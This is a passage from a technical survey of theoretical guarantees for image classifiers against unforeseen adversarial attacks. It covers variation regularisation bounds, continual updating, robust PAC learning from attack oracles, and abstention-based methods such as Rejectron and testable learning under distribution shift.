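The simplest stronger attack makes the same kind of change with a higher limit. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several $\ell_\infty$ radii and tested each network at all of them. The network trained at 1/255 classified 86.8% of images correctly at that radius, 51.0% at 4/255 and 20.5% at 8/255. A network trained at 8/255 classified 43.1% correctly at 8/255. The first network's accuracy at 1/255 does not predict its drop at larger radii, and in general no measurement inside the trained-for set $A$ can bound the loss on a larger set $A'$ unless we also assume something about the model. Dai and colleagues make such an assumption about the network's internal features, and bound the extra loss by how far an attacker can move those features.

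### The theorem and its proof

Split the model into a feature extractor $h$, which turns an image into a vector of numbers, and a top classifier $g$, which turns that vector into one score per class, so that $f(x)=g(h(x))$. Where to make the cut is a free choice. It can come just before the last layer, or $h$ can be the whole network and $g$ can do nothing. The variation of $h$ over an attack set $N$ is

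$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2 .$$

Neither of the two points has to be the clean image, and the label plays no part.

A function is Lipschitz with constant $c$ if moving its input by a distance $t$ never changes its output by more than $ct$. Suppose that the loss is Lipschitz in the scores with constant $\rho$, and that $g$ is Lipschitz with constant $\sigma$. Then for every $A'$ that contains $A$,

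$$R_{A'}(f)-R_A(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,A').$$

To prove it, take one labelled image $(x,y)$. Let $x_1$ be the point of $A'(x)$ with the highest loss and $x_2$ the point of $A(x)$ with the highest loss. The worst-case loss on this image rises by

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell(f(x_1),y)-\ell(f(x_2),y)&\le\rho\,\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert_2\\
&=\rho\,\lVert g(h(x_1))-g(h(x_2))\rVert_2\\
&\le\rho\,\sigma\,\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\\
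&\le\rho\,\sigma\max_{u,v\in A'(x)}\lVert h(u)-h(v)\rVert_2 .
\end{aligned}$$

The first line follows from the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the second from the definition of $f$, and the third from the Lipschitz constant of $g$. For the last line, $x_2$ lies in $A(x)$ and therefore in $A'(x)$, so the distance between the two feature vectors cannot exceed the largest distance between the feature vectors of any two points in $A'(x)$. Averaging over the data gives the theorem.

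The proof uses nothing about $A$ except that it lies inside $A'$. The bound is therefore the same whether $A$ is almost as large as $A'$ or contains only the clean image. If the two sets are equal, the true rise is zero, but the bound is still $\rho\sigma V(h,A)$. Dai and colleagues also prove a tighter version, in which $x_2$ is the point of $A(x)$ whose features are closest to those of $x_1$. The loss there is at most the highest loss in $A(x)$, so the argument still works:

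$$R_{A'}(f)-R_A(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\;\mathbb{E}\max_{x_1\in A'(x)}\;\min_{x_2\in A(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2 .$$

This is zero when the sets are equal, and small when every image in $A'(x)$ has nearly the same features as some image in $A(x)$.

Neither version covers the 0/1 loss, which jumps at the decision boundary and so has no Lipschitz constant. Cross-entropy is Lipschitz in the class scores (the logits), with $\rho=\sqrt2$. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities, minus 1 at the correct class, and the length of this vector is at most $\sqrt2\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. In most of their experiments, Dai and colleagues took $h$ to be the whole network up to the logits, which gives $\sigma=1$.

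### From the known attack to the unknown one

A defender who does not know $A'$ can't measure $V(h,A')$. Dai and colleagues get round this with an expansion function $s$, an idea they adapted from work on domain generalisation. It must be increasing, with $s(v)\ge v$, it must fall to $s(0)=0$ without a jump, and it must satisfy $V(h,A')\le s(V(h,A))$ for every feature extractor $h$ in the class under consideration. If such a function exists,

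$$R_{A'}(f)-R_A(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,s\big(V(h,A)\big).$$

Because $s$ is increasing, the defender can lower the right-hand side by lowering $V(h,A)$, without knowing $A'$ or $s$. This works only if such an $s$ exists.

It does for linear features, $h(x)=Wx+b$, when both attack sets are built from $\ell_p$ balls. The theorem requires the condition number of $W$, the ratio of the most to the least that it stretches any direction, to be at most some constant $B$. For $\ell_2$ balls of radii $\varepsilon_1<\varepsilon_2$, write $w_{\max}$ and $w_{\min}$ for those two stretching factors. Two points in the larger ball are at most $2\varepsilon_2$ apart, so $V(h,A')\le 2\varepsilon_2w_{\max}$. The smaller ball contains points $2\varepsilon_1$ apart, so $V(h,A)\ge 2\varepsilon_1w_{\min}$. Dividing one by the other gives

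$$V(h,A')\;\le\;B\,\frac{\varepsilon_2}{\varepsilon_1}\,V(h,A).$$

The condition on $B$ is unnecessary. Any $\ell_p$ ball fits inside a large enough copy of any other, and enlarging a ball by a factor of $c$ multiplies the feature distances of a linear map by $c$. So if $A(x)$ enlarged by a factor of $c$ contains $A'(x)$, then $s(v)=cv$ works for every linear $h$.

If $A$ contains only the clean input, then $V(h,A)=0$ for every $h$. Because $s(0)=0$, an expansion function can then exist only if $V(h,A')$ is also zero for every $h$, meaning that every $h$ in the class is constant over $A'$. Outside that case, the bound gives no guarantee for ordinary training without an attack.

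Dai and colleagues say it is unclear whether an expansion function exists for neural networks. For the class of all networks, there can be none, even if $A$ is large. Suppose that one pixel is black in every image, as the corners of MNIST digits are, and let $h$ output the amount by which that pixel exceeds 0.3, or zero if it doesn't. A single rectified linear unit, the standard building block of these networks, computes $h$. The variation of $h$ is zero over the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.3 and positive over any larger one. Adversarially trained MNIST networks learn first-layer filters that work in much the same way, so the example is fairly realistic. Any positive result would have to cover a narrower class, perhaps the networks that a particular training method produces.

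### Slopes fitted to trained networks

Dai and colleagues relied on measurements instead of a proof. For each of two training attacks, they collected 315 checkpoints of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, some with a penalty on variation and some without. They measured each checkpoint's variation over $A$ and over $A'$, and drew the lowest straight line through the origin that lay on or above all 315 points. The table compares the slopes of these lines with the largest slope that any linear $h$ could need. The last column is the fitted slope times $\sqrt2$, which is the bound on the rise in cross-entropy for a network whose variation over $A$ is 1.0.

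| Trained-for set | New attack | Slope limit, linear $h$ | Fitted slope | Bound on rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | 2 | 1.72 | 2.43 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 15.9 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 3.5 | 16.12 | 22.8 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_2$, 1 | 2 | 1.14 | 1.61 |

A classifier that gives each of the ten classes the same probability has a loss of $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ under any attack. A network that was perfect on $A$ could therefore satisfy a bound of 2.43 and still do worse than a uniform guess once the radius doubles, and a bound of 22.8 rules out almost nothing. Assuming a variation of 1.0 is also favourable for $\ell_\infty$ training, since one network trained this way had a variation of 4.90 without the penalty and 0.98 with it.

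The slopes describe 315 checkpoints of one architecture on one dataset, and nothing guarantees that another network will fall below the line. Dai and colleagues compared the losses the lines predict with those the attacks reached. For the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks with the radius doubled, the predictions were loose but held as upper limits. The predicted loss was 12.85 against a measured 2.44 without the penalty, and 3.64 against 1.76 with it. For the $\ell_2$-trained networks at radius 1, the attacks exceeded the predicted limits, reaching 1.93 against a limit of 1.91 without the penalty and 1.51 against 1.16 with it.

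The theorem is sound, so some input to those predictions must be too low. The most likely one is the $\ell_2$ variation. Dai and colleagues estimated variation with a gradient search for the two most distant points, which can underestimate it but cannot overestimate it. Two of the fitted slopes also suggest an underestimate. If a network is roughly linear over these distances, doubling the radius should about double the variation, yet the fitted slope is 1.14. The slope of 16.12 is more than four times the largest slope a linear map could require. Strong non-linearity might explain both, but 300 untrained networks with random weights gave similar slopes, 1.18 and 13.43, which makes a weak search more plausible than an effect of training.

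### Variation regularisation

If an expansion function does exist, training should keep $V(h,A)$ small. Variation regularisation adds it to the adversarial training loss as a penalty:

$$\min_f\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in A(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\Big].$$

The first maximum is the usual PGD search. For the second, PGD starts from two random points in the ball and moves both at once to push their feature vectors apart. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where each column after "Own attack" allows the attacker either the training attack or the one named:

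| Training | $\lambda$ | No attack | Own attack | $\ell_\infty$, 12/255 | $\ell_2$, 1 | StAdv | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0 | 82.83% | 47.47% | 28.09% | 24.94% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.5 | 72.91% | 48.84% | 33.69% | 24.38% | 18.62% | 12.59% |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 0 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 6.44% | 34.72% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 1 | 85.21% | 67.38% | 13.43% | 40.74% | 34.40% | 11.77% |

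The last column also includes a recolouring attack. Accuracy on the training attack holds up, and the largest gains are against StAdv, which slightly bends the image. The improvement also appears when results are averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. Accuracy against all attacks rose from 2.2% to 13.4% with $\ell_\infty$ training and from 0.5% to 11.6% with $\ell_2$ training.

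The figures are still low in absolute terms. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has zero variation and scores 10% on CIFAR-10 against any attack, so 12.59% is barely better than ignoring the image. The theorem bounds only the rise in loss from $A$ to $A'$, and a model can keep that rise small by being worse on $A$. This happened to some extent in one $\ell_\infty$-trained network, where the penalty raised the cross-entropy on the training attack from 0.93 to 1.26. A weaker penalty ($\lambda=0.3$) kept clean accuracy at 79.4%, but accuracy against all attacks was only 8.3%.

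Dai and colleagues checked for gradient masking with AutoAttack. Its gradient-free attack succeeded on no images where its other three attacks had failed, which is reassuring for the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ columns. However, AutoAttack does not cover StAdv, where most of the gain is. Another of their experiments shows that a weak search can greatly overstate robustness. A network trained on recolouring without the penalty scored 86.6% against the ten-step attack used in training, but 39.1% when the same attack ran for 100 steps. A network trained with the penalty scored 72.9% against the 100-step attack. The penalty seems to have helped here by stopping the network from overfitting to a short search, a benefit unrelated to larger attack sets.

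Training directly on all four test attacks gave 27.2% accuracy against the worst of them and 77.8% on clean images, so the penalty recovers well under half of what a defender could get by knowing the attacks. On CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, adding the penalty to $\ell_\infty$ training raised accuracy against all attacks only from 2.4% to 3.5% and lowered clean accuracy by six points. The penalty worked better with perceptual adversarial training, raising accuracy under the strongest perceptual search from 9.8% to 30.8% without lowering clean accuracy.

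Dai and colleagues write that the bounds "can be quite loose" and may not predict the loss on unforeseen attacks well. They also write that the penalty's success depends on an expansion function that nobody has proved to exist for neural networks. The penalty lowers clean accuracy and can triple the computation needed for training.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Every model did worse than random guessing against the attack that most reduced its accuracy.

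A later comparison also raises doubts about why the penalty works. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a larger network on $\ell_\infty$ attacks and tested it against twelve types of attack. Variation regularisation raised accuracy against the worst of the twelve from 1.3% to 5.1%, and average accuracy from 48.7% to 50.5%. Penalising how far the logits move when random noise is added to the image takes much less computation, and it gave 8.4% and 51.6%. The noise was far larger than any change the training attack allows, so this penalty does not target variation over $A$. The gains may come from general smoothness. However, the noise penalty cut accuracy on the training attack from 51.0% to 40.6%, while accuracy with variation regularisation was 51.5%.

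### Updating the model as attacks appear

In *Position*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argued that defenders should stop expecting one fixed model to resist every future attack. They proposed a standard called continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender learns of new attack sets over time and updates the model. The error must stay below one threshold for attacks the defender has known for a while. It may rise to a higher threshold just after a new attack appears, but must come back down within a set period. In a harder version, which they call adversarial resilience, the defender never learns how the new attack works and sees only the altered inputs that arrive after deployment.

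Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues built the first defence designed for the easier version, with a theorem to motivate it. Take a fixed model and two attack sets $A_1$ and $A_2$, neither of which has to contain the other, and let $d_k(x)$ be the farthest that attack $k$ can move the logits from their value on the clean image $x$. If the loss is bounded and Lipschitz with constant $\rho$, then with high probability over $n$ freshly drawn images,

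$$\big|R_{A_1}(f)-R_{A_2}(f)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\rho}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i)+d_2(x_i)\big)+\text{a sampling term},$$

where the sampling term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The proof follows the same Lipschitz argument, except that it goes from one altered image to the other by way of the clean one.

The result is tidier without the requirement that one set contain the other, but it does not solve the defender's problem. If $A_2$ is an attack that has not appeared yet, nobody can measure $d_2$, and a penalty on the known attack lowers only $d_1$. The defender still needs an expansion function to conclude that $d_2$ falls too.

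Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues derive a penalty from this, equal to the average of $d_k$ over the training images. It lies between half the variation and the full variation, by the triangle inequality, and computing it requires a search for one point instead of two. They trained a network on $\ell_2$ attacks, then introduced StAdv, $\ell_\infty$ and recolouring in turn, training for ten more epochs each time. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy against the worst of the attacks introduced so far.

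| Further training on | $\ell_2$ | + StAdv | + $\ell_\infty$ | + recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 69.7% | 41.1% | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| New attack only, with penalty | 69.8% | 55.0% | 36.7% | 19.2% |
| One known attack per batch | 69.7% | 48.1% | 29.0% | 29.4% |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 69.8% | 55.8% | 35.7% | 34.9% |
| Worst known attack for each image | 69.7% | 51.3% | 35.2% | 36.0% |

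Networks that train only on the newest attack lose accuracy against earlier ones. For example, accuracy against StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.2% when the network was next trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The penalty slows this loss, and so does continuing to train on old attacks, which a defender can always do because the methods for generating them remain available.

The method with the best final figure in the table does not use the penalty. Its training times add up to about 27 hours, nearly the same as for the best penalised method, whereas training from scratch on the worst of all four attacks took 61 hours and reached 37.4%. The penalty has two advantages that the final figure does not reflect. It adds time mostly to the initial training, so each later update takes about three hours, compared with between four and eight and a half for the unpenalised method. It also gives some protection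 before the first update. Before training on any StAdv images, the penalised network scored 48.2% against that attack, compared with 2.1% for the unpenalised one.

An update can also weaken the model against attacks that have not arrived yet. When the penalised network trained on StAdv and $\ell_2$ attacks together, its accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks fell from 34.0% to 15.4%. The order in which attacks appear therefore matters, as does the choice of the first one. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues leave open which attack should come first. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) offers some evidence. Training on Gabor noise, which overlays the image with striped patterns, improved robustness to many other types of attack, while training on JPEG changes did the most harm.

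The penalty helped less on ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, and generally did not help on CIFAR-100. On both datasets, training from scratch on all the attacks worked better than updating. There is also no theory yet of how the risk changes from one update to the next. The theorem compares two attacks on one fixed model, so it does not cover updates, which change the model.

Other adaptation methods have no such bound. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) adapts to each new attack from a few examples. But according to Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, the attacks it considers all search the same $\ell_\infty$ set in different ways, so it deals with better searches more than with larger sets. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) keeps specialised sub-networks and learns how to combine them as attacks change.

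Hou and Liu avoid updates by giving a single network the attack's radius as an extra input that rescales its internal features. When they supplied the correct radius, the network scored 93.9% on clean images and 45.2% under attacks of radius 8/255. In practice nobody knows the radius in advance, and with the input fixed at 8/255, clean accuracy fell to 87.4%. They also report good results at radii missing from training, such as 5/255 and 7/255, but these attacks are not stronger than those trained on, because their balls lie inside the 8/255 ball used in training.

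## Guarantees when the attack set is unknown

The variation bound still requires some knowledge of how the new attack set relates to the old one. Two other lines of theory avoid this requirement. In the first, the learning algorithm can query an attacker during training. In the second, it receives the unlabelled inputs it must classify and can abstain on some of them.

Both belong to PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which studies how many examples an algorithm needs to reach an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. In this section $\varepsilon$ always means this error, not the radius of an attack. The number of examples depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of candidate classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line, which label a number "yes" only if it is above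 some cut-off, have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no". If some classifier in the class makes no errors, ordinary learning takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning takes no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, when the attack set is known. Robust learning takes more examples when the attack set is unknown.

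### Learning from an attacker

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, gave the learner a mistake oracle instead of a description of the attack set. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example $(x,y)$, and the oracle returns either an altered version of $x$ from the attack set that the classifier gets wrong or a statement that the set contains none.

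Montasser and colleagues describe a case in which a defender with only an ordinary learning algorithm and the oracle needs as many oracle calls as there are possible alterations, which is far too many for images. They therefore start from an online learner, an algorithm that classifies examples one at a time and updates itself after each mistake. It has a mistake bound $M$ if it makes at most $M$ mistakes on any sequence of examples that some classifier in the class would label correctly. The bound holds even when an attacker picks such a sequence to cause as many mistakes as possible.

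The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Take the next labelled example and submit it to the oracle with the current classifier.
2. If the oracle returns a successful alteration, pass it to the online learner with the correct label, and continue with the updated classifier.
3. Stop once the same classifier has survived $k=\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac{M+1}{\delta}$ examples in a row.

The proof assumes that some classifier in the class has an adversarial risk of zero. That classifier labels every returned alteration correctly, so the online learner makes at most $M$ mistakes and the algorithm goes through at most $M+1$ classifiers. A classifier with an adversarial risk above $\varepsilon$ survives $k$ new examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k\le e^{-\varepsilon k}=\delta/(M+1)$. Adding this up over all $M+1$ classifiers, the probability of stopping at a bad one is at most $\delta$.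 Montasser and colleagues give the bound

$$2\,\frac{M}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{M}{\delta}$$

for the number of examples and also for the number of oracle calls.

For example, suppose each input has 100 yes/no features, and the correct label is "yes" if at least one feature from some unknown subset is present. An online learner can start by treating all 100 features as relevant. It can then only err by answering "yes" when the label is "no", and after each such mistake it rules out every feature present in that input. Each mistake removes at least one feature, so $M=100$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, the algorithm stops once a classifier survives 185 examples in a row, and the bound is about 37,000 examples and as many oracle calls. Direct counting gives a tighter bound of about 18,700 examples, because there are at most 101 classifiers and each uses at most 185 examples.

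The attack set does not appear in this calculation, and it can contain any number of changes to the features, as long as they leave the correct label unchanged. A defender worried about several attack sets can build an oracle for each and call them in turn, which gives an oracle for their union, as Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) note in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*.

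### What it costs not to know the set

The reliance on an online learner is unavoidable. Montasser and colleagues (2021) proved that a class is robustly learnable from a mistake oracle, whatever the attack set, exactly when it has a finite mistake bound. The lowest achievable mistake bound for a class is its Littlestone dimension, which can be much larger than its VC dimension.

For threshold classifiers with 65,536 possible cut-offs, a learner that always tries the middle of the remaining range makes at most 16 mistakes, and no learner can guarantee fewer. Montasser and colleagues proved that for the worst attack set, every algorithm needs at least about 8 oracle calls, even if it knows the distribution of unaltered data exactly, so collecting more of that data cannot remove the need for these calls. If the cut-off can be any real number, no finite number of calls is always enough, although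 the VC dimension is still 1. Linear classifiers with real-valued weights have the same problem, because they include the thresholds. For classes in general, the proven lower bound on calls is only of the order of $\log\log$ of the Littlestone dimension, far below the number known to suffice.

Computers store weights with finite precision, so a real network has a finite mistake bound, but that bound may be too large to be useful. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. At 32 bits each, they have at most $2^{350\text{ million}}$ possible settings. For a two-class problem, a learner could keep every setting that fits the labels so far and predict by majority vote, though this would take far too much computation to run. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of the remaining settings, so $M$ is at most about 350 million. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as before, the sample bound is about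 340 billion examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

A class of networks may also contain no classifier with zero adversarial risk. For this case, Montasser and colleagues give an algorithm that produces a classifier whose risk is at most twice the lowest in the class, plus $\varepsilon$. If the best classifier has a risk of 30%, the bound allows 60%, which is worse than guessing at random between two labels. Another of their algorithms removes the factor of two, but the number of oracle calls it may need grows exponentially with the number of examples.

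### Imperfect attackers and changing ones

Adversarial training follows much the same loop with PGD in place of the oracle, but PGD can miss adversarial examples. Montasser and colleagues therefore also studied a learner with access only to a particular attacker $\mathbb A$, which may be imperfect. If some classifier in the class withstands $\mathbb A$ completely, the numbers of examples and calls needed have bounds of the same order as before. But the result now covers only $\mathbb A$, which will fool the final classifier on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new examples. The guarantee does not limit how often a stronger attacker can succeed, even one that only runs the same search for more steps within the same attack set.

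All these results require the attacker to exist at training time. An oracle for a very wide set of attacks, such as all changes a person would not notice, would cover future attacks within that set, but nobody knows how to build one. Without such an oracle, the guarantees do not cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Montasser and colleagues also prove a guarantee that covers future attacks if the learner keeps updating after release. Whenever an attack succeeds, the learner receives the altered input and its correct label. At most $M$ attacks can then succeed in total, no matter who the attackers are or how their methods change. In the example with 100 features, that means at most 100 successful attacks. The bound follows directly because each successful attack is a mistake by the online learner, which makes at most $M$ mistakes. This result is probably the closest theory has come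 to the continual updating that Dai, Xiang and colleagues called for.

The bound limits how many attacks succeed but not when, so all 100 successes could come on the first day. The guarantee also requires that someone notice each success and supply the right label, and that one classifier in the class be right on everything the attackers will ever submit. A hundred failures might be acceptable in a spam filter, but the guarantee is of little use in a system where a single failure is a disaster.

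### Refusing some inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the attack set and allows the test inputs to be anything. In its strictest setting, the learner trains a classifier $f$ on $n$ labelled examples from some distribution. An adversary who knows $f$, the training data and the correct labelling rule then replaces any number of $n$ ordinary test inputs with inputs of their choice. The learner sees the resulting test inputs, without labels, and decides which to refuse to classify. The correct rule must belong to a known class of VC dimension $d$ and stay the same between training and testing.

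The learner must be able to refuse inputs and to see the test inputs before choosing which to refuse. If it could not refuse, it would have to guess the labels of inputs unlike any it has trained on. If it had to choose before seeing the test inputs, an adversary who found one input that it accepts and mislabels could submit that input $n$ times.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train $f$ so that it makes no errors on the training data.
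2. Search the class for a classifier $c$ that agrees with $f$ on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If $c$ and $f$ disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, refuse every input on which they differ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and classify what remains with $f$.

The correct rule is a candidate for $c$ because it fits the training data. So when the algorithm stops, $f$ differs from the correct rule on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs among those it has not refused.

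For the refusals, each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. No round removes a training example. The refused region is thus one that a few classifiers from a simple class can describe and that contains none of the $n$ training examples, so new inputs from the same source rarely fall into it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of ordinary inputs that the algorithm refuses is at most

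$$\frac1n\Big(\frac{2d}{\varepsilon}\log_2 2n+\log_2\frac1\delta\Big).$$

Lowering $\varepsilon$ raises this limit. With $d=10$, $n=100{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the limits on errors and refusals are equal at about 6%. This value shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes roughly four times the data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no algorithm can do better than the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 1% in this example. Ordinary learning achieves roughly $d/n$, which is 0.01%.

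The 6% limit on errors is a share of all test inputs, including refused ones, so an algorithm that refuses 95% of them and gets the other 5% wrong still meets it. The limit on refusals applies only to ordinary inputs. For the whole test set, it rises by the share of inputs that the adversary has replaced. If an attacker adds faint noise to every image, every input has been replaced, and the theorem allows the algorithm to refuse them all. An adversarially trained network would at least classify some of those images correctly.

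The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and it doesn't require an attacker at training time. However, the algorithm needs the batch of test inputs before it gives its answers. A website that rechecks uploaded images every night can meet this requirement, but a car that has to react to its camera at once can't. The class of rules must also be simple. A large network's VC dimension is likely to be in the millions, which puts the bound far above 100% with 50,000 training images. The guarantee is also weaker when even the best rule in the class makes errors. If that rule may err on 2% of both the training and the test data, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and refusals both stay below 5%.

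Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version on handwritten letters, with 56,000 training images of eight lower-case letters. Half of their adversarial test set consisted of ordinary letters. The other half consisted of 3,000 near-copies of one misclassified image for each letter, differing from it in a single pixel. They compared their method with SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain but does not use the test inputs. It had an error rate of only 0.81% on a test set that mixed in capital letters, but 76.78% on the adversarial one. (The latter figure must refer to the near-copies alone, since SelectiveNet made almost no errors on ordinary letters.)

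The simplified method trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and refuses to classify any input that clearly looks like a test input. With a suitable cut-off, it made few errors and refused few ordinary letters. However, the attack used thousands of near-copies of eight images, which is about as easy to spot as an attack can be, and the adversary did not try to fool the second classifier.

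### Accepting or declining a whole test set

Rejectron also has a computational problem. Step 2 requires the best classifier in the class for an arbitrary labelling of the data, and finding it is NP-hard even for very simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, found efficient algorithms by making the refusal coarser. Their learner sees labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs, then either declines the test set as a whole or accepts it and outputs a classifier. Two conditions must each hold with probability at least $1-\delta$:

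- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the classifier's error on the test distribution is at most $\varepsilon$.
- Completeness: if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

The test inputs can follow any distribution, but the training inputs must follow a convenient one, such as a Gaussian. The basic method compares moments, which are the averages of each feature, of each product of two features, and so on up to some degree. If any moment of the test inputs differs noticeably from its training value, the learner declines to classify them. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and classifies by the polynomial's sign.

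This works for classes in which every rule lies between two low-degree polynomials whose average squared gap is small on the training inputs. The squared gap is a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments of the inputs. If the learner has checked that these moments match between the training and test inputs, the average squared gap must also be small on the test inputs. The same argument applies to the squared difference between the fitted polynomial and either bounding polynomial, so a good fit on the training data carries over to the test data.

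The number of moments grows quickly, reaching about 4.6 million with 100 features and degree 4. For linear classifiers, Klivans and colleagues found faster methods, including one that runs in polynomial time if the boundary passes through the origin. But some classes are far harder to learn this way than without a shift. For convex regions in $m$ dimensions, the running time must grow like $2^{m}$, up to a constant in the exponent, instead of roughly $2^{\sqrt m}$.

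An attacker facing such a learner can submit inputs that fail the check, in which case the learner declines, or inputs that pass it, in which case the classifier is right on nearly all of them. The learner does not need to know how the attack works. But acceptance covers only the distribution that batch of test inputs came from. A later attack produces a different distribution, so the learner has to run the check again on new inputs. The definition also fixes the test distribution before the learner produces its classifier, so, unlike the theorem for Rejectron, it doesn't by itself cover an attacker who studies the finished classifier.

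This definition allows the learner to decline whenever anything has changed, even if the lighting is slightly different or an attacker has spoiled only a small part of the batch. If no rule in the class fits both the training and the test labels, the error limit rises by a multiple of the joint error, which is the lowest sum of source and target error that any one classifier in the class can reach. Klivans and colleagues proved that some dependence on the joint error is unavoidable.

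### Faster algorithms and harder limits

Most of these algorithms handle classes much simpler than neural networks. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extended the accept-or-decline approach to regression and to some neural networks. Its algorithms match the best known running times for ordinary learning when the training inputs are bounded.

The assumptions about the training inputs are hard to remove. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that without them, declining whole test sets is no easier than refusing single inputs. A learner that declines a test set has at least weakly distinguished its inputs from the training inputs. Their construction amplifies this weak distinction by splitting the input space into three kinds of region. In the first, the learner accepts and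 its classifier is reliable. In the second, nearly all inputs come from the test data, and the construction refuses them. In the third, nearly all inputs come from the training data, so errors there add little to the test error. Earlier work gave strong evidence that refusing single inputs is intractable for linear classifiers, and the equivalence extends that evidence to declining whole test sets. The problem becomes tractable for linear classifiers if the learner can request correct labels for inputs it chooses before the test data arrive.

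*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a much faster way to refuse individual inputs when the training distribution is convenient. The method repeatedly searches for a region that contains current test inputs much more often than training inputs, and refuses every input in it. For rules that join $s$ "and" conditions with "or", the exponent in the running time falls from about $\sqrt s$ to about $\log^2 s$. The method also yields a learner that must accept a test set whenever the test distribution is close to the training distribution, which removes some needless refusals.

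Their error limit shows how costly imperfect labels remain. Let $\eta$ be the share of training-like inputs that the learner may refuse. Split the joint error into its training part $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ and its test part $\lambda_{\text{test}}$, and let $\mathrm{opt}$ be the lowest training error in the class. The share of test inputs that the learner accepts and gets wrong is then at most

$$\lambda_{\text{test}}+\frac1\eta\big(\lambda_{\text{train}}+\mathrm{opt}\big)+\varepsilon.$$

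If $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ and $\mathrm{opt}$ are both 1% and $\eta$ is 5%, the middle term alone is 40%. Allowing more refusals lowers it, but at a refusal rate of 20% it is still 10%.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) generalises Rejectron from single predictions to sequences of actions learned from demonstrations. The system can abstain by stopping when the environment no longer behaves as it did in training.

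Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightened what acceptance means. Under the usual definition for imperfect labels, the error limit is the joint error plus $\mathrm{opt}$ plus $\varepsilon$. If the best classifier errs on 2% of the data and nothing has shifted, this allows an error of about 6%. Stavropoulos bounds a different quantity:

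$$\max_{c}\Big(\Pr_{\text{test}}[f(x)\ne c(x)]-\Pr_{\text{train}}[c(x)\ne y]\Big),$$

where $c$ ranges over the class. Take the classifier $c$ that attains the joint error. Wherever $f$ is wrong on the test data, either $f$ disagrees with $c$ or $c$ is wrong as well. So the test error of $f$ is at most this quantity plus the joint error, and the 6% becomes 4%. A learner can estimate the new quantity from labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs. It can't estimate the joint error, because that depends on the test labels. An attack that leaves no classifier in the class right on both the old and the new inputs can therefore make the true error large without any sign of it in the data that the learner sees.

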